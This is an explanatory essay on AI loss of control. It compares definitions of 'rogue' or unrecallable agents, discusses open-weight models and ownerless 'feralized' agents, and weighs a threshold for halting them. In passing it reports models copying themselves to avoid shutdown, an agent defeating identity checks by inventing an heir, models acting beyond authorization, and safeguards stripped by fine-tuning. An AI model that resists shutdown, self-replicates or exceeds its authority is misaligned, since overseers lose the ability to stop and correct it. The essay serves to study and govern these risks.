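Being beyond recall does not seem to be enough to make something rogue. Nobody can stop every running copy of gpt-oss-120b or regain exclusive control of the model, and the same is true of every other widely downloaded model. But it is hard to call these models rogue when each is a file that does nothing until someone runs it.

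The better reply to the argument is that most of the control has passed to the people who download the model. Each of them can monitor, restrict and switch off their own copy. Every running copy is therefore normally under someone's control, although nobody can halt all of them. Another reply is that the argument is about agents, and a file of weights is not an agent. This is correct, but anyone with suitable hardware can turn the file into one.

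Many people misuse the control they gain by downloading a model's weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* counts thousands of open text models that people have trained specifically to disable their safeguards. Developers can do little in response. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes hidden fingerprints that can help trace an altered model to its source, but these are harder to preserve once people have the weights, and tracing a copy does not stop it from running.

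For these reasons, the MAIAM paper opposes publishing the weights of the most capable models, but it supports preserving the benefits of open weights for less capable ones. People can run open models privately, adapt them to neglected languages and audit them without the developer's permission. Both these benefits and the risks come from the loss of central control.

Publishing a model's weights does not by itself create a rogue agent, but it removes one way of stopping any agent that uses them, because no model company can cut the agent off. This makes the agent harder to recall if the person who built it loses the power to halt it.

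### What others count as loss of control

Researchers and lawmakers more often define "loss of control" than "rogue". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organization Apollo Research, reviewed these definitions and found no consensus. The definitions differ on how capable the AI has to be, whether people lose control or only oversight, and whether they can get control back.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that an AI system operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", whereas the 2025 edition referred to "no clear path to regaining control". The new wording covers cases in which people know how to stop a system but doing so would cause enormous losses, as with an agent on a network that millions use. Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts the report's definition in a framework for responding to AI systems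 that are already outside human control. The difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" matters for planning such a response because a government can prepare for the losses an override would cause, but if no override is possible, it can only prepare to live with the damage the system does.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a broader definition, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes. It covers risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", even if they might later regain that ability. A bill by US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, focuses on behavior such as disobeying instructions, exceeding the intended scope or subverting a shutdown mechanism.

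METR's 2024 threat model of "rogue replication" covers agents that copy themselves and keep themselves running without human control. This is closer to the idea of an agent beyond recall, but it excludes a single agent that never copies itself, such as Costanza.

Hu and Fangting instead call an agent *feralized* when it has lost the person or group it worked for. Its owner may have died or lost the keys, or may be a DAO whose members have stopped taking part. The agent then changes without anyone correcting it. Its memory grows, new models replace old ones, and the market favors whatever behavior keeps it funded. As with Costanza, a donation can revive it after it runs out of money. Such an agent can be dangerous without rebelling or malfunctioning. Hu and Fangting cite an estimate that free-ranging cats kill 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States, using abilities that were useful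 to people when the cats lived with them.

These definitions differ widely on two test cases: an agent that obeys its maker but that nobody can stop, and one that disobeys but that the company running it can switch off.

| Definition | Obedient agent that nobody can stop | Disobedient agent that its company can stop |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Can count, since someone may design it that way | Does not count |
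| EU code of practice | Counts | Counts if nobody can reliably direct it |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Probably does not count | Counts |
| Bollinger and colleagues | Does not count if a person directs it to do harm | Counts, to some degree |
| Hu and Fangting's "feralized" agent | Counts only after it loses its owner | Does not count |

None of these definitions treats being beyond recall as both necessary and sufficient for calling an agent rogue. The Safety Report's definition comes closest, but it focuses on severe cases in which a system uses advanced abilities to undermine oversight, so it would probably not cover a photo-retouching agent.

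Stix and colleagues rate cases by severity and by persistence, which is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. Being beyond recall increases only persistence. Their three categories run from *deviation*, which is mild and easy to contain, through *bounded* loss of control to *strict* loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction. An agent that is permanent but harmless doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, which is a weakness if agents like Costanza become common.

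### Defiant, ownerless and forgotten agents

An agent can resist being stopped, have no owner or be forgotten without being beyond recall. These properties often occur together, and people tend to imagine that an unrecallable agent has all of them.

An agent can resist shutdown and still be easy to stop. In the Fudan University experiments, some models copied themselves after learning that someone planned to shut them down, but the researchers owned the machine and could turn it off. An agent that no one can stop may also not resist at all. Hu and Rong write that there may be no one able to carry out an order to terminate an agent on decentralized infrastructure, "not because of defiance, but because of architectural impossibility". Tests for defiant behavior will therefore miss an agent that is hard to stop only because of where it runs.

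An agent can also **have no owner** and still be something a group of people could stop. An appeals court found that nobody owns Tornado Cash's pools, yet Ethereum's validators could together make them unusable. Having an owner does not guarantee control, either. Hu and Fangting invented a technical standard, dated 2035, that would require every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and an heir, then looked for ways to defeat it. In their final scenario, an agent hires people to pass its identity checks, invents a human heir and in effect inherits itself, so no real person is in charge even though its paperwork is perfect.

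A program can still be stopped after the people who launched it **forget or abandon** it. PlugX's operators lost control of many infected computers, but Sekoia gained the ability to make the worm on them delete itself. Conversely, an agent may be impossible to stop even though thousands of people watch it every day.

An agent that defies people is likely to require technical fixes, one without an owner raises questions of liability, and a forgotten one mostly has to be found. Calling all three rogue obscures which problem needs solving.

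### A scale or a threshold

Recall can be treated as a matter of degree because everything it depends on varies: how many people have to agree, what they have to give up, how long they take and how much they recover. Hu and Rong describe a spectrum of hardness for the same reason. Chin and colleagues add that control depends on who has it and at what level. A launcher can lose control of an agent while a government keeps control of the payment system the agent uses.

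A scale can also register problems before they become permanent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates three recent incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. In each, a model broke through its limits and acted against real systems without specific authorization. At Level 5, according to the institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, corrective measures no longer work and the harm is widespread. With only a yes-or-no category, the three incidents would have to count as either a complete loss of control or no loss at all.

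The case for a threshold is that some changes are abrupt. A launcher's mistake wastes time and money while any copy of the stop key exists, but it may be permanent once the last copy is gone. Qu and colleagues also arrange agents on a spectrum, yet their condition for persistence, that agents are copied faster than they are taken down, is a threshold. Bollinger and colleagues note that the early AI safety literature mostly treated loss of control as a threshold too, with a sufficiently capable system either staying under human control or not. Laws and contracts also need a line, because a regulator has to either allow an agent or forbid it.

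These positions are compatible if the line depends on how much harm the agent can do. Suppose that people are willing to risk a loss of *L* and that the agent can cause at most *h* in damage per day. Somebody then has to be able to halt it within

*T* = *L* / *h* days.

If the acceptable loss is $100,000 and the agent can lose no more than $1,000 a day, people have 100 days to stop it, which is enough time to gather ten strangers if stopping it requires them. If the agent can lose $1 million an hour, they have six minutes. A company that needs a day to use its off switch would then be far too slow, even though it can recall its agent.

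The formula works only if someone can estimate the damage and put a limit on it. If an agent can copy itself, *h* may grow every day, and many people would not accept any value of *L* for harms such as deaths. In these cases, requiring a working override before launch is safer than relying on a calculation.
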